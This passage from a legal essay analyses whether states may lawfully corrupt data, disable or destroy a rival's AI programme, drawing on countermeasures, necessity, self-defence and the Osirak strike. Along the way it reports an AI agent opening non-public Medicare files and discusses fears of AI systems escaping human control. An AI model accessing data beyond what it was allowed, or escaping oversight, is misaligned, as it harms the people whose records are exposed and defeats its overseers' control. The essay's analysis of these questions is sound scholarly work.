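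The corruption operation is the hardest to classify, as it was for coercion, because the machines run exactly as before and only the data and the resulting model are worse. State B could argue from Costa Rica's position, which recognises a loss of functionality when a database on which a system relies stops functioning as intended. But State B can often restore a clean copy of the data, so the loss need not be permanent. Israel told the July 2026 session that data "lacks a meaningful physical manifestation" and warned against assuming that rules made for the physical world apply to it unchanged. By contrast, Schmitt reports that France regards any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach.

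State B might do better to argue that State A interfered with a governmental function, since it would not have to show damage. Training a general-purpose model is not such a function, because companies routinely do it. The government's decision to make AI a national priority does not change this, just as tourism does not become a governmental function when a ministry promotes it. If the army has commissioned the model for air defence, however, the laboratory is helping to perform a state task, as the universities do in Schmitt's pandemic example. Corrupting its data would then probably breach State B's sovereignty. The Czech test would also require the corruption to disrupt the function significantly, which a short delay to an experimental model might not do.

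Whether a non-coercive operation against a civilian model is unlawful depends on which government's threshold the assessor applies. France would find a breach of international law and Britain would not, while the Tallinn Manual leaves the question open.

### Spying and recruited insiders

International law does not generally prohibit peacetime espionage. States punish captured spies under domestic law and expel foreign officers, but they seldom accuse one another of breaking international law merely by spying. The Tallinn Manual says espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be.

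The copying operation is therefore probably lawful if State A damages nothing on the way in, because it leaves State B's systems working and does not interfere with any governmental function. But according to the CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, France counts any unauthorised penetration of its systems as a breach, and Iran also counts intrusions into private systems. More specific rules limit what spies may take. The official correspondence of diplomatic missions is inviolable wherever it is stored, according to the CCDCOE's *Scenario 02* on espionage against government departments, but model weights have no such protection.

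State A might instead recruit an engineer who works at State B's laboratory. If he acts on State A's instructions, the law treats his acts as State A's own. State B then has a stronger case for a breach than it would against a remote operation, because a state may not normally exercise its powers on another's territory without consent. The Tallinn experts thought an agent who installs malware by hand inside another country violates its sovereignty. Most thought the same of an agent who only spies there, but a few thought the long practice of espionage had created an exception. The British position concerns cyber activity, so it does not clearly excuse what an agent does in person.

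An engineer whom State A recruits inside the programme may already live in State B and be allowed to enter the building, unlike an agent sent across the border. State B can then object only to what he does for State A. That objection is strong if he sabotages the programme and weaker if he copies files, because states have long recruited informants in each other's institutions. If the officer who recruits him is a diplomat, State A also breaches diplomatic law, which requires diplomats to respect the host country's laws.

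### The premise that no rule forbids sabotage

Corn and Jensen are right in their Lieber Institute analysis that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such. But that does not by itself support their conclusion that nothing else bars an operation that is neither a use of force nor an intervention.

That conclusion holds only if there is no sovereignty rule or if the operation stays below the threshold for violating it. Corn and Jensen do not discuss the rule. This is consistent with Corn's earlier view, since he and Taylor had already argued against the rule, but it leaves the conclusion unsupported for readers who accept the rule.

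States' tolerance of spying is also poor evidence that they tolerate sabotage. Spying usually leaves the target's systems unchanged, while sabotage is meant to make something work worse. Most governments that accept the rule identify a breach by damage and loss of functionality. Brazil also reminded the 2026 session that a failure to protest does not amount to acceptance.

Corn and Jensen's argument is stronger for data corruption, the type of operation they mainly discuss. Corrupting data may be lawful even if one accepts the Tallinn rule, provided that it breaks nothing and the model is civilian. That conclusion does not extend to sabotage in general, because many other operations would disable or damage equipment.

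### Harm that spreads to third states

An operation against State B's programme may also affect countries outside the dispute. NotPetya struck Ukraine, but Moynihan describes it as an indiscriminate attack on companies and governments across Europe. Cloud computing makes such effects more likely, because customers in several countries may depend on the same service, and a laboratory in State B may rent servers in State C.

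If State A disables those servers, the effect occurs on State C's territory, so State C may have its own sovereignty claim. A breach of sovereignty does not normally require intent, so State C generally does not have to show that State A meant to harm it. Most definitions of intervention do require intent, so State C could hardly argue that an accident was intervention. The sovereignty rule is therefore often a third state's only realistic basis for a complaint, and on the British view a third state may have no basis at all.

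State B's own position is less certain if its data are stored abroad. Schmitt gives the example of Estonian government data on servers in Luxembourg. An attack on the data affects Luxembourg's territory, and lawyers have not settled whether Estonia could complain of interference with its governmental functions. State B would face the same difficulty if State A corrupted military training data that State B had stored in State C. State B could still allege intervention, because the rule against intervention does not depend on where the servers are.

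State A must therefore assess the operation separately for each country it may affect. Corrupting data on a shared platform might break nothing in State B but cause a hospital system in State C to fail. The operation could then be lawful towards State B but unlawful towards State C.

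## Whether catastrophic risk can excuse the operation

A government that sabotages a rival's AI programme will probably say that it acted to prevent a disaster. The Friendly Relations Declaration seems to rule out this defence, because it forbids intervention "for any reason whatever". But international law recognises a few general excuses for breaching its rules, and two could be relevant to an operation below the level of force. These are countermeasures, which respond to an earlier wrong, and the plea of necessity. Secret sabotage of a programme that has harmed nobody does not qualify as a countermeasure. It could satisfy the plea of necessity only with much better evidence of danger than governments have made public.

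### Denying coercion instead of excusing it

Milanovic warns that, because the non-intervention rule makes no exception for good purposes, anyone who approves of a measure has a strong incentive to deny that it was coercive. The argument from catastrophic risk can go wrong in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, answer the charge of coercion by calling MAIM's threats self-defence, which gives a reason for the threats but does not show that they put no pressure on anyone. One can check for this mistake by changing only the motive. Suppose State A corrupts the same data twice, once because it fears human extinction and once because it wants to dominate its region. State B loses the same amount of control each time, so a lawyer who finds coercion only in the second case is judging State A's motive.

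State A can still legitimately argue that its operation falls outside the rule, either because the corruption was too slight to take control away from State B or because State B already had a duty to stop. Milanovic prefers to deal with justified pressure through the second argument, but it does not help State A here, because State B has no obligation to end its programme. State A therefore has to rely on the general excuses, and Milanovic expects little from them. Consent does not help, since a state that validly agreed to an act was not coerced, and he thinks necessity could excuse intervention only very exceptionally.

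### What a countermeasure requires

Most of the conditions for countermeasures come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Governments disagree about whether all of these conditions are customary law, but Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, finds that the general conditions apply to cyber operations too. Her main example is the ransomware that crippled Costa Rica's customs, payroll and health systems in 2022. If a foreign state had been responsible, Costa Rica could have disabled the servers behind the attack or frozen that state's assets, even if doing so would normally be unlawful.

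The target state must already have committed a wrong, and a reasonable belief that it has is not enough. If State A is mistaken, it is responsible for its own breach, although Dias notes that good faith might count in its favour when a court assesses that responsibility. A state also may not take countermeasures against a wrong it merely expects. In a statement reproduced in the CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, Austria says that the law of state responsibility cannot justify preventive cyber measures before any wrong has occurred, such as hiding "logic bombs" (code that does damage when triggered) in another state's networks.

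Most preventive sabotage fails this condition, because training a powerful model is not in itself a wrong against State A. State A objects to what State B might later do with the model, or to what the model might do if its developers lost control of it.

State A could argue that the wrong has already begun. Dias accepts that a rapid series of cyberattacks may form a single continuing wrong, so that the victim can respond before the next attack arrives. Denmark says that a state need not suffer actual harm before it responds, which would cover an attack that the state's defences stopped. But both arguments require that somebody has launched an attack, so neither applies to an AI programme from which no attack has come.

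A countermeasure must also aim to make the target state stop its wrongful act or repair the damage. This seems to exclude secret sabotage, because a state that does not know it is under pressure cannot respond by complying. But Dias argues that a state may sometimes enforce compliance directly, for instance by remotely disabling the computers from which an attack is coming. On her reading, State A could secretly shut down State B's cluster if State B were using it to attack State A's hospitals, but could not also corrupt the data for State B's next model, because that would do nothing to end the attack.

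Milanovic is stricter about using intervention itself as a countermeasure. In his example, State A funds rebels in State B, and State B responds by funding rebels in State A and telling State A that it will stop when State A does. He thinks a countermeasure can excuse intervention only in this kind of case. The corruption operation does not respond to an earlier wrong, and the state carrying it out does not tell the target what would make it stop.

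A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury the state has suffered. In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice applied this condition to a dispute over the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams and locks together. Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment, and Czechoslovakia later diverted the river on its own territory. The Court held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore not a lawful countermeasure.

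The Court could measure Czechoslovakia's response against a wrong it had already suffered. State A has suffered no wrong, so it would have to measure the sabotage against a catastrophe that may never happen. If the feared catastrophe is human extinction, almost any response would look proportionate, and the proportionality requirement would no longer limit what State A could do.

Countermeasures must also be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. State B could often replace corrupted data with a clean copy, but only if it knew about the corruption, so the damage continues while State A stays silent. Of the four operations, the disabling operation most closely resembles a countermeasure in form, since State A can end the outages at any time and has told State B what it wants. It still does not qualify, because State A demands that State B give up a lawful programme. The destruction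 operation is ruled out for the further reason that a countermeasure may not involve force.

### Secrecy and prior notice

Under the Commission's articles, an injured state must call on the wrongdoer to meet its obligations before it takes countermeasures. It must also give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. Many governments think cyber operations call for more flexibility.

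Britain goes furthest in excusing states from giving notice before they take countermeasures. Its 2021 statement, on the Cyber Policy Portal, says that a state might not have to make the initial call to comply or warn of countermeasures when it responds to a covert intrusion or when its countermeasure depends on covert capabilities. Israel says there is no absolute duty to give notice, because an opponent who expects a cyber operation may be able to block it. According to the CCDCOE, Norway allows a state to omit notice that would reveal sensitive methods or prevent the measure from working, and Costa Rica waives the procedural steps if they would defeat the measure's purpose.

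Other governments follow the Commission's text more closely. The Netherlands, France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland accept exceptions for urgent cases. Austria and the Czech Republic also allow a state to act urgently without notice, but their statements do not clearly exempt it from first calling on the wrongdoer to stop. Brazil questions more broadly how far the Commission's rules on countermeasures are customary law, and warns that attackers can disguise themselves so that a victim retaliates against the wrong state.

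Secrecy alone therefore does not rule out a countermeasure, at least on the British and Israeli views. But these exceptions only relax the procedure for a state that has already suffered a wrong. Britain still requires that any decision to act without notice be necessary and proportionate to the aim of making the wrongdoer comply. A state that corrupts a rival's data to prevent a future danger cannot meet that requirement, because there is no breach to end.

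In 2020 the US Defense Department's general counsel said that officials may not know in time whether a hostile cyber act is unlawful or which state is responsible for it. He thought such circumstances were common, and said that countermeasures "would not be available" in them. He was speaking of cyber activity already under way, and the case for countermeasures is weaker against a programme that has harmed nobody.

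### When a private developer's system causes the harm

In June 2026 an AI agent of the American company OpenAI opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's nationality alone would not entitle Australia to take countermeasures against the United States. Australia could take them only against a state that had wronged it, and a company's conduct normally counts as a state's only if, for example, the state directed or controlled it.

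Australia would therefore have to identify a wrong by the United States itself, most plausibly a failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm abroad. Whether that duty covers AI is unsettled. Dias describes a similar gap in the Costa Rican case, where criminal groups based in Russia demanded the ransom. If they acted alone, a state with influence over them could be responsible only for failing to prevent the attack. Australia would likewise need evidence of what American officials knew, or should have known, about the agent and what they could reasonably have done about it.

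If Australia proved such a failure, it could press the United States to supervise these agents properly or repair any damage, but it could not sabotage OpenAI's next model on the ground that the company had been careless. Sabotage would be out of proportion to the injury, which was the opening of some files, and would do far more than secure proper supervision. Countermeasures may incidentally affect private property, such as a server that the responsible state is using for an attack, but a state may not direct them at a private company for the company's own conduct.

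Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to begin when a developer loses control of its system, perhaps without its government's knowledge. Countermeasures are a remedy against a state that has broken its obligations, so they are poorly suited to this danger.

State A may answer that an AI catastrophe would harm every country, so any state should be able to act for all of them. A right to take countermeasures on behalf of others would let more states respond to a wrong, but State B would still have to commit one first. Some governments accept countermeasures by states that were not directly injured, if the wrongdoer broke an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. Austria gives aggression and genocide as examples. France rejects collective countermeasures, Canada does not yet see enough practice to support them, and Dias finds the evidence for such a right insufficient,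 though growing.

### The conditions for the plea of necessity

The plea of necessity avoids this problem, because a state can invoke it against a country that has done nothing wrong, but its conditions are strict. Under Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The plea also fails if the state invoking it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it broke excludes the plea.

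State B could naturally argue that the Declaration's words "for any reason whatever" exclude the plea of necessity. But those words may mean only that no motive takes an act outside the non-intervention rule. A general excuse such as necessity applies to an act that has already breached the rule, and the Declaration does not mention such excuses. If Milanovic is right that necessity might exceptionally excuse intervention, the rule does not exclude the plea completely.

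The plea cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which no state may depart. Most lawyers count the prohibition of force among these norms, and on that view the plea cannot excuse the destruction operation. It could in principle excuse the corruption and disabling operations. The copying operation is probably lawful and so needs no excuse.

Preventing human extinction, or the loss of control over a system that could kill large numbers of people, is an essential interest on any view. In the Danube case the Court accepted that protecting the natural environment could be one, so an interest can be essential even when the state's survival is not at stake. The argument that keeping a technological lead is an essential interest is much weaker. A government that pleads necessity would therefore have to say whether it was preventing a loss of control or domination by its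 rival. Preventing domination might qualify if the rival planned conquest, but not if the rival was merely succeeding in lawful competition.

### Whether the peril is imminent

An AI catastrophe would be grave, but a state would find it much harder to show that one is imminent. The main authority on imminence is the Danube judgment, in which Hungary argued that the dams threatened Budapest's drinking water and the river's ecology. The Court replied that imminence goes far beyond possibility, that a state must establish the peril at the time it acts, and that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" does not suffice.

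On the Court's reasoning, a distant peril might still be imminent if its occurrence was already "certain and inevitable". If a factory's waste were seeping towards a neighbouring country's only reservoir and was certain to reach it in twenty years, that country might be able to plead necessity today. Hungary's plea failed because the dangers it described were uncertain, and most of them were also remote.

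The fear of AI is hard to fit into this test because experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Published forecasts of when AI will match human professionals range from the next few years to the middle of the century. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think a race for superintelligence could cause a dangerous confrontation within a decade, but they doubt that one country would gain a large lead, since capabilities may keep advancing without a sudden jump. Even people who take the risk of extinction seriously usually express it as a probability. A government might sensibly make great sacrifices to avoid a one-in-ten chance of extinction, but extinction at those odds is not certain and inevitable.

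State A has some support in the International Law Commission's commentaries on the draft articles (2001), where the commentary on Article 25 allows some uncertainty about the future as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. State A therefore does not have to prove that a catastrophe will happen on a particular day. It would, however, need evidence about State B's own project, not just about the dangers of the technology in general. For instance, it could show that the project had built a system its engineers could not control and was about to connect it to military networks.

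State A could also ask the courts to take precaution more seriously. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, examines why the Court did not apply the precautionary principle in the Danube case. Herczegh (1997), dissenting in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, complains that the Court gave ecological considerations only a modest place. The Court's 2025 climate opinion pays much more attention to uncertain risks. State A could argue that a court would now treat Hungary's fears, and State A's, with more sympathy.

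This argument turns a duty of precaution into an excuse for interference. Under the climate opinion, a state must take care over risks that arise in its own territory, so State B would have to investigate the dangers of its programme. The opinion does not release other states from their obligations towards State B. If a plausible but unproved danger were enough to release them, a government could excuse almost any interference with foreign technology by pointing to a serious scientific dispute.

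### Whether sabotage is the only way

A state cannot plead necessity if it had a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The Commission's commentary expressly counts cooperation with other states and through international organisations as an alternative. The Court applied this condition strictly in the Danube judgment. It found that Hungary could have protected Budapest's water by other means, such as treating it, and did not accept the higher cost as a reason not to.

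In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American government announced a channel for AI incidents. While such talks are open, neither government can easily claim that secret sabotage is its only way to deal with the other's programme, because it could first use the talks to explain what it fears and to ask for safeguards or an inspection.

The existence of a dialogue does not settle the matter for good, because talks may stall or come too late to avert an imminent danger. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that each side might struggle to verify that the other was keeping an agreement to slow down. State A's claim would be much stronger if it had disclosed its evidence and asked State B to pause one dangerous training run, and State B had refused. Even then, State A would have to explain why it could not go to the UN Security Council, strengthen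 its own defences or withhold chips, if it controlled their supply.

State A must also show that sabotage would safeguard the interest it wants to protect. MIRI doubts that it would. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice the interference and go back to an earlier version. In the war games MIRI describes, each side's covert sabotage slowed the other's AI development but never halted it. State A could reply that a delay gives governments time to agree on safeguards. This is a fair answer if State A uses the time to negotiate rather than to extend its own lead.

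### Harm to others and the state's own AI race

State A's act must not seriously impair an essential interest of State B or of the international community. If State B's project were about to kill most of humanity, stopping it would serve State B's interests too, and this condition would be easy to meet. State B's interests carry more weight when the danger is less certain. Ruining a model that State B needs for air defence could leave its population exposed to attack. The corruption operation might increase the danger if State B unknowingly deployed a damaged and less predictable system. The harm could also spread through a shared cloud service to countries with no part in the dispute.

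A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, which is a serious obstacle for the states most likely to carry out such an operation. In the Danube case the Court said that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved a peril, because it had helped to bring the situation about. Hungary had signed the treaty and later pressed for the work to go faster, a few months before stopping it. According to the Commission's commentary, the contribution must be substantial, so a minor part in events does not rule out the plea.

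A state that is racing to build the most powerful AI contributes more than a minor part to the danger it invokes. If it fears that an AI system will escape human control, its own laboratories may be creating the same danger. If it fears that its rival is cutting corners on safety, its own speed gives the rival a reason to do so. State A may say that it joined the race only because State B was already in it, but State B will say the same. The Court also did not require Hungary to be the sole cause of the situation it relied on.

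A state without an advanced AI programme could meet this condition more easily, although it might lack the means to disrupt another state's. A state that had paused its own most dangerous work would also have a better case than one that sabotaged its rival while continuing that work. This is awkward for MAIM, which expects the leading AI powers to police each other, because those with the strongest reason to watch their rivals are among the least able to plead necessity.

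### What a state can know about a rival's project

Every version of the plea depends on evidence, and critics of MAIM doubt that a foreign government could gather enough. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might conceal its data centres or spread training across many sites. Even an openly run project might not reveal how dangerous its systems are. Progress also comes in small steps, so it is hard to say which step would justify a response.

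MIRI adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. They may also extend a model's abilities after training by giving it new tools or letting it work more independently. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting the private opinions of engineers it is spying on. MIRI also argues that a state cannot solve the problem by threatening sabotage to obtain inspections, because it would need the information from those inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

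Defenders of MAIM think the critics exaggerate. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research without human help, each improvement speeding up the next. He expects this to take months and thinks a rival could detect and disrupt it. A reply published beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that current large projects depend on concentrated computing power, which makes them easier for states to watch and cripple. These points are stronger evidence that State A would find the project than that the project would end in catastrophe.

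The strongest reply to the critics is that, although the evidence will be incomplete, a government that waits until the danger is certain may have no time left to act. MIRI reports that some people expect self-improving AI to advance too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. In that case, the condition of imminence could permit sabotage only when it was too late to work. Someone who takes this possibility seriously can reasonably ask why the law should protect State B's freedom at the risk of everyone's lives.

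The speed of AI development is a good reason not to require that a peril be only days away to count as imminent, and the Danube judgment does not require this. But a state must still show that the peril is real. If the speed of development excused it from doing so, any state could use that excuse against any advanced programme, including State A's own. Two frightened governments could then lawfully sabotage each other on the same evidence. Having little time also makes mistakes more likely, and when an operation is secret, no outsider can correct a mistake before the damage is done.

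A plea of necessity is most plausible in a narrow emergency. Suppose State B's own engineers warn that they are losing control of a system, State B's government refuses to stop it, and State A has reliable evidence of both. Temporarily shutting down that system would have a much better claim to necessity than secretly corrupting the data for future models, because State A could explain the danger at once and end the shutdown when the danger passed. Even if the plea succeeded, State A might still owe State B compensation for its losses.

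## Whether catastrophic risk permits preventive force, and what Osirak shows

Most lawyers think the plea of necessity cannot excuse force. A state that wrecks a rival's data centre to prevent a catastrophe must therefore rely on self-defence or on the authority of the UN Security Council.

A state needs to justify an operation as self-defence only if the operation is itself a use of force. Corn and Jensen point out in their Lieber Institute analysis that debates about how early a state may defend itself "quickly fall away" for data poisoning and most other cyber sabotage. Those debates matter for the destruction operation, and for an outage severe enough to kill hospital patients. State A would then have to show that State B had attacked it or was about to. A state is probably allowed to strike first when an attack is about to happen, but governments have never accepted a general right to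 destroy another country's technology because of what that country might later do with it.

### How early a state may defend itself

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, it requires a state to wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, names several eminent lawyers who read it this way, including Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin. Supporters of this reading want a clear rule, and they fear that if states may strike first, each will try to strike before the other. Deeks thinks this is now the minority view.

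Many governments and lawyers accept anticipatory self-defence, the use of force against an attack that is about to happen. They argue that the word "inherent" preserves the right as it stood before the Charter. The usual formula for that older right comes from the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship that Canadian rebels were using. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The standard modern example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in 1967, after Egypt massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran.

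Few lawyers accept preventive self-defence, which is force used before anyone can say when or where an attack will come. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General endorsed force against an imminent attack, but said that a state with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the Security Council.

An intermediate view is that an attack counts as imminent once the victim has its last chance to stop it. Deeks calls this pre-emptive self-defence and treats it as a separate category. Its supporters say that Webster's formula suited an age of ships and marching armies. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, for example, argues that a nuclear attack can be imminent when a conventional one would not be, because a government cannot protect its people once the weapon is on its way. The United States claimed such a right in 2002, even where the time and place of the attack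 remained uncertain. Deeks reports that Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom have defended similar claims in some situations.

The last-chance argument replaces Webster's test of how soon the attack will come with a test of how soon defence will become impossible, which may be years earlier. Supporters therefore add the safeguard that the adversary must have both the intention and the capacity to attack. In Deeks's example, a state could strike a weapons store if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not if it merely worried that the owner might do so one day.

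The American lawyer Matthew Waxman gives the main reason for keeping the stricter test. Waiting until an attack is about to happen makes it more likely that a government has tried everything else first, and it gives the adversary time to reveal its real intentions. This reason is especially strong when the evidence comes from spies.

### The strike on Osirak

The leading case on preventive force is Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. France had supplied the reactor, also known as Tamuz 1, and Iraq was completing it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The 70-megawatt reactor was designed to run on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is also suitable for weapons. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but did not destroy the reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing a French technician and, on the usual count, ten Iraqi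 soldiers. Israel claimed responsibility the next day.

The UN Security Council (1981) took up Iraq's complaint on 12 June. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, said that his country had exercised its inherent right of self-defence under Article 51. He argued first that Iraq was building a bomb. France had agreed to supply about 80 kilograms of enriched uranium and had delivered 12. Two more shipments would bring the total to 36 kilograms, which he said was enough for one weapon. Iraq had refused a less enriched fuel and was acquiring a laboratory that could extract plutonium. Blum also doubted that a country with vast oil reserves needed nuclear energy. He estimated that Iraq could have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s.

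He then argued that Iraq would use them. It had joined the Arab wars against Israel, had refused to sign an armistice, and still considered itself at war. Its government had declared in 1980 that Israel was not a state and had called for war against it by all means.

Finally, he argued that Israel had to act in June or, in practice, leave the reactor alone. Israel had spent years asking France and others to stop helping Iraq, without success. The reactor would start operating within weeks, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Blum quoted the Cambridge lawyer Derek Bowett, who had written that no state can be expected to wait for a first attack that may destroy its capacity to resist.

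Israel argued that it was facing its last chance to act against Osirak, two decades before the United States made its own last-chance argument in 2002. But what Israel was about to lose was the chance to bomb the reactor without causing radioactive fallout. By Israel's own estimate, Iraq was still several years from having a nuclear weapon, and further still from attacking with one.

Iraq replied that the reactor was for peaceful purposes and that inspectors had confirmed this. Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material on their last visit, in January 1981. Israel had not joined the treaty. Iraq asked the Council to impose sanctions and open Israel's nuclear sites to inspection.

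France gave the most detailed technical answer, at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) on 15 June. Its ambassador said that the reactor was a copy of one operating at Saclay, in France. He said that inspectors would notice if Iraq diverted the fuel, and that the fuel would no longer be suitable for explosives once it had been in the reactor. To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to rebuild the installation and handle tons of dangerously radioactive material, which nobody could hide. He added that a government that wanted a bomb would have chosen an easier route, such as buying centrifuges. France was not a neutral witness, because it was defending its own sale, but the inspectors' findings supported it on the most important point, that no material was missing.

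### Why the Council condemned it

The members of the Council agreed that the attack was unlawful, but their reasons differed in part. Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, applied Webster's formula, which requires that there be no moment for deliberation. He said that Israel's months of planning and rehearsal were hard to reconcile with that requirement, and that owning a nuclear research centre was not an armed attack. Spain went further and argued that the Charter allows no preventive action at all, because such action would make one state "judge, party and policeman" over another.

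Britain's ambassador was more careful, saying that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity" for self-defence. Britain would not have needed the second point if it had thought that only a completed attack could trigger the right. Japan said that Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA. China warned that on Israel's reasoning a state could bomb any factory it imagined to be working against it. UN Security Council records show that Ireland found it worrying that Israel also claimed a right to do the same again.

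On 19 June the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, in which it strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any such acts "or threats thereof". The Council described the attack as a serious threat to the whole system of safeguards, said that Iraq was entitled to redress for the destruction, and asked Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to develop technology and nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It did not impose the sanctions Iraq had requested.

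All fifteen members voted for the resolution, according to the UN Security Council's voting record, including the five permanent members, any of which could have vetoed it. The United States, Israel's closest ally, supported it on a narrow ground. Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick explained that her government considered the attack unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

### What Osirak can establish

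Osirak does not show where coercion begins, so it is the wrong precedent for arguing that secretly corrupting data is intervention. Israel bombed the reactor openly and everyone treated the attack as force, so nobody had to ask whether destroying a foreign programme without making a demand is coercive.

Osirak is strong evidence of what states think the law on preventive force is, and much better evidence than the silence that followed Stuxnet. Israel made an explicit legal claim and set out the facts it relied on, and governments with very different interests rejected the claim within two weeks.

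But the resolution does not set out a general theory of self-defence, and the states that supported it relied on at least three. For Spain, Israel's claim failed because there had been no armed attack. Britain added that there was no urgent need, and the United States objected that diplomacy was still possible. The vote therefore shows that none of these theories justified attacking a reactor that was under inspection and whose danger was several years away, but it does not show that the Council rejected anticipatory self-defence.

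The inspections also limit the comparison with AI. Several governments relied on the IAEA when they rejected Israel's account of the facts, and no agency inspects AI laboratories in the same way. State A could argue that the Council would have been more sympathetic if Iraq had kept inspectors out. It may be right, but without inspectors State A would also have less evidence of its own. A state that claims self-defence has to show that it faced an attack, not just that nobody has ruled one out.

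### Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

Historians disagree about what the raid achieved. Its defenders note that Iraq lost its reactor and still had no bomb when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked the former commander of Israel's air force, saying the 1981 raid had made the coalition's task much easier.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a more mixed conclusion in a 2011 study that drew on new Iraqi sources. She found that Israel's attack on the reactor, which inspectors could visit, forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a new, secret weapons programme. By her account, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later.

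Defenders of the raid can answer that Iraq wanted a bomb anyway and would have built one sooner with a reactor. Nobody can test this, since it depends on what Saddam Hussein would have decided if Israel had not attacked. The Iraqi sources still make it unsafe to treat Osirak as a proven success.

The dispute matters because force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack. This condition is separate from the plea of necessity. Lawyers judge whether force was necessary by what a government could reasonably know when it acted, so a disappointing result does not make a strike unlawful. But a government deciding today can know about Osirak, so it has to ask whether a strike would remove the danger or persuade its rival to continue in secret and with more determination.

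That question is difficult for anyone defending an attack on a data centre. Iraq lost its reactor at Osirak but kept its scientists. State B would keep its engineers, their research and probably copies of its models. It might then spread its computing across many hidden sites, which State A would find harder to monitor. State A could reply that advanced chips are scarce, so the loss would set State B back for years. That is a good argument if State B cannot replace the chips, but even then the attack would only delay the programme.

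### Syria in 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near al-Kibar, in Syria. The CIA later identified it as a nearly complete reactor, probably built with North Korean help to produce plutonium. Other governments said almost nothing. Deeks notes that the attack hardly met the *Caroline* test, because Syria was some way from having material for a weapon and further from having the weapon itself. She suggests that governments may have become more willing to accept early force against weapons of mass destruction, but says one case cannot prove it.

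The facts were also worse for Syria than for Iraq, which had built its reactor publicly and let inspectors in. Syria had built its reactor in secret, with help from a government that few others wished to defend. The CIA published a video and a detailed briefing to support its account, and the IAEA later found uranium particles at the site. Deeks doubts that these differences fully explain the contrast with 1981.

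I think two further facts explain much of the silence over Syria. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, so in 2007 it made no legal claim that other governments could accept or reject. Syria denied building a reactor, so it had little reason to demand a full debate about one. In 1981, by contrast, Israel publicly defended its attack and Iraq asked the Security Council to act. The silence over Syria is therefore weak evidence of a new rule, for much the same reasons as the silence over Stuxnet.

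### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites and military commanders. On 22 June the United States joined the campaign, striking three nuclear sites, including Natanz, in Operation Midnight Hammer. This time both governments made legal claims. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to stop Iran from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. Israel described its campaign as a last opportunity to remove an existential threat. It also argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in 2024.

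The argument from an existing conflict differs from the argument about a future bomb. If two states are already fighting and the right of self-defence has not lapsed, the defender does not have to show that a new attack is imminent. Blum made a similar argument in 1981, when he said that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel, and Otunnu answered that a state of war does not justify everything. State A cannot use this argument, whatever its merits in 2025, because it is at peace with State B.

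Israel's claim about a future Iranian bomb met the same objection as its claim at Osirak. As the Israeli campaign began, Milanovic wrote that it was almost certainly illegal on the facts then public, even if one accepts anticipatory self-defence. He saw no good evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon. The US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building one.

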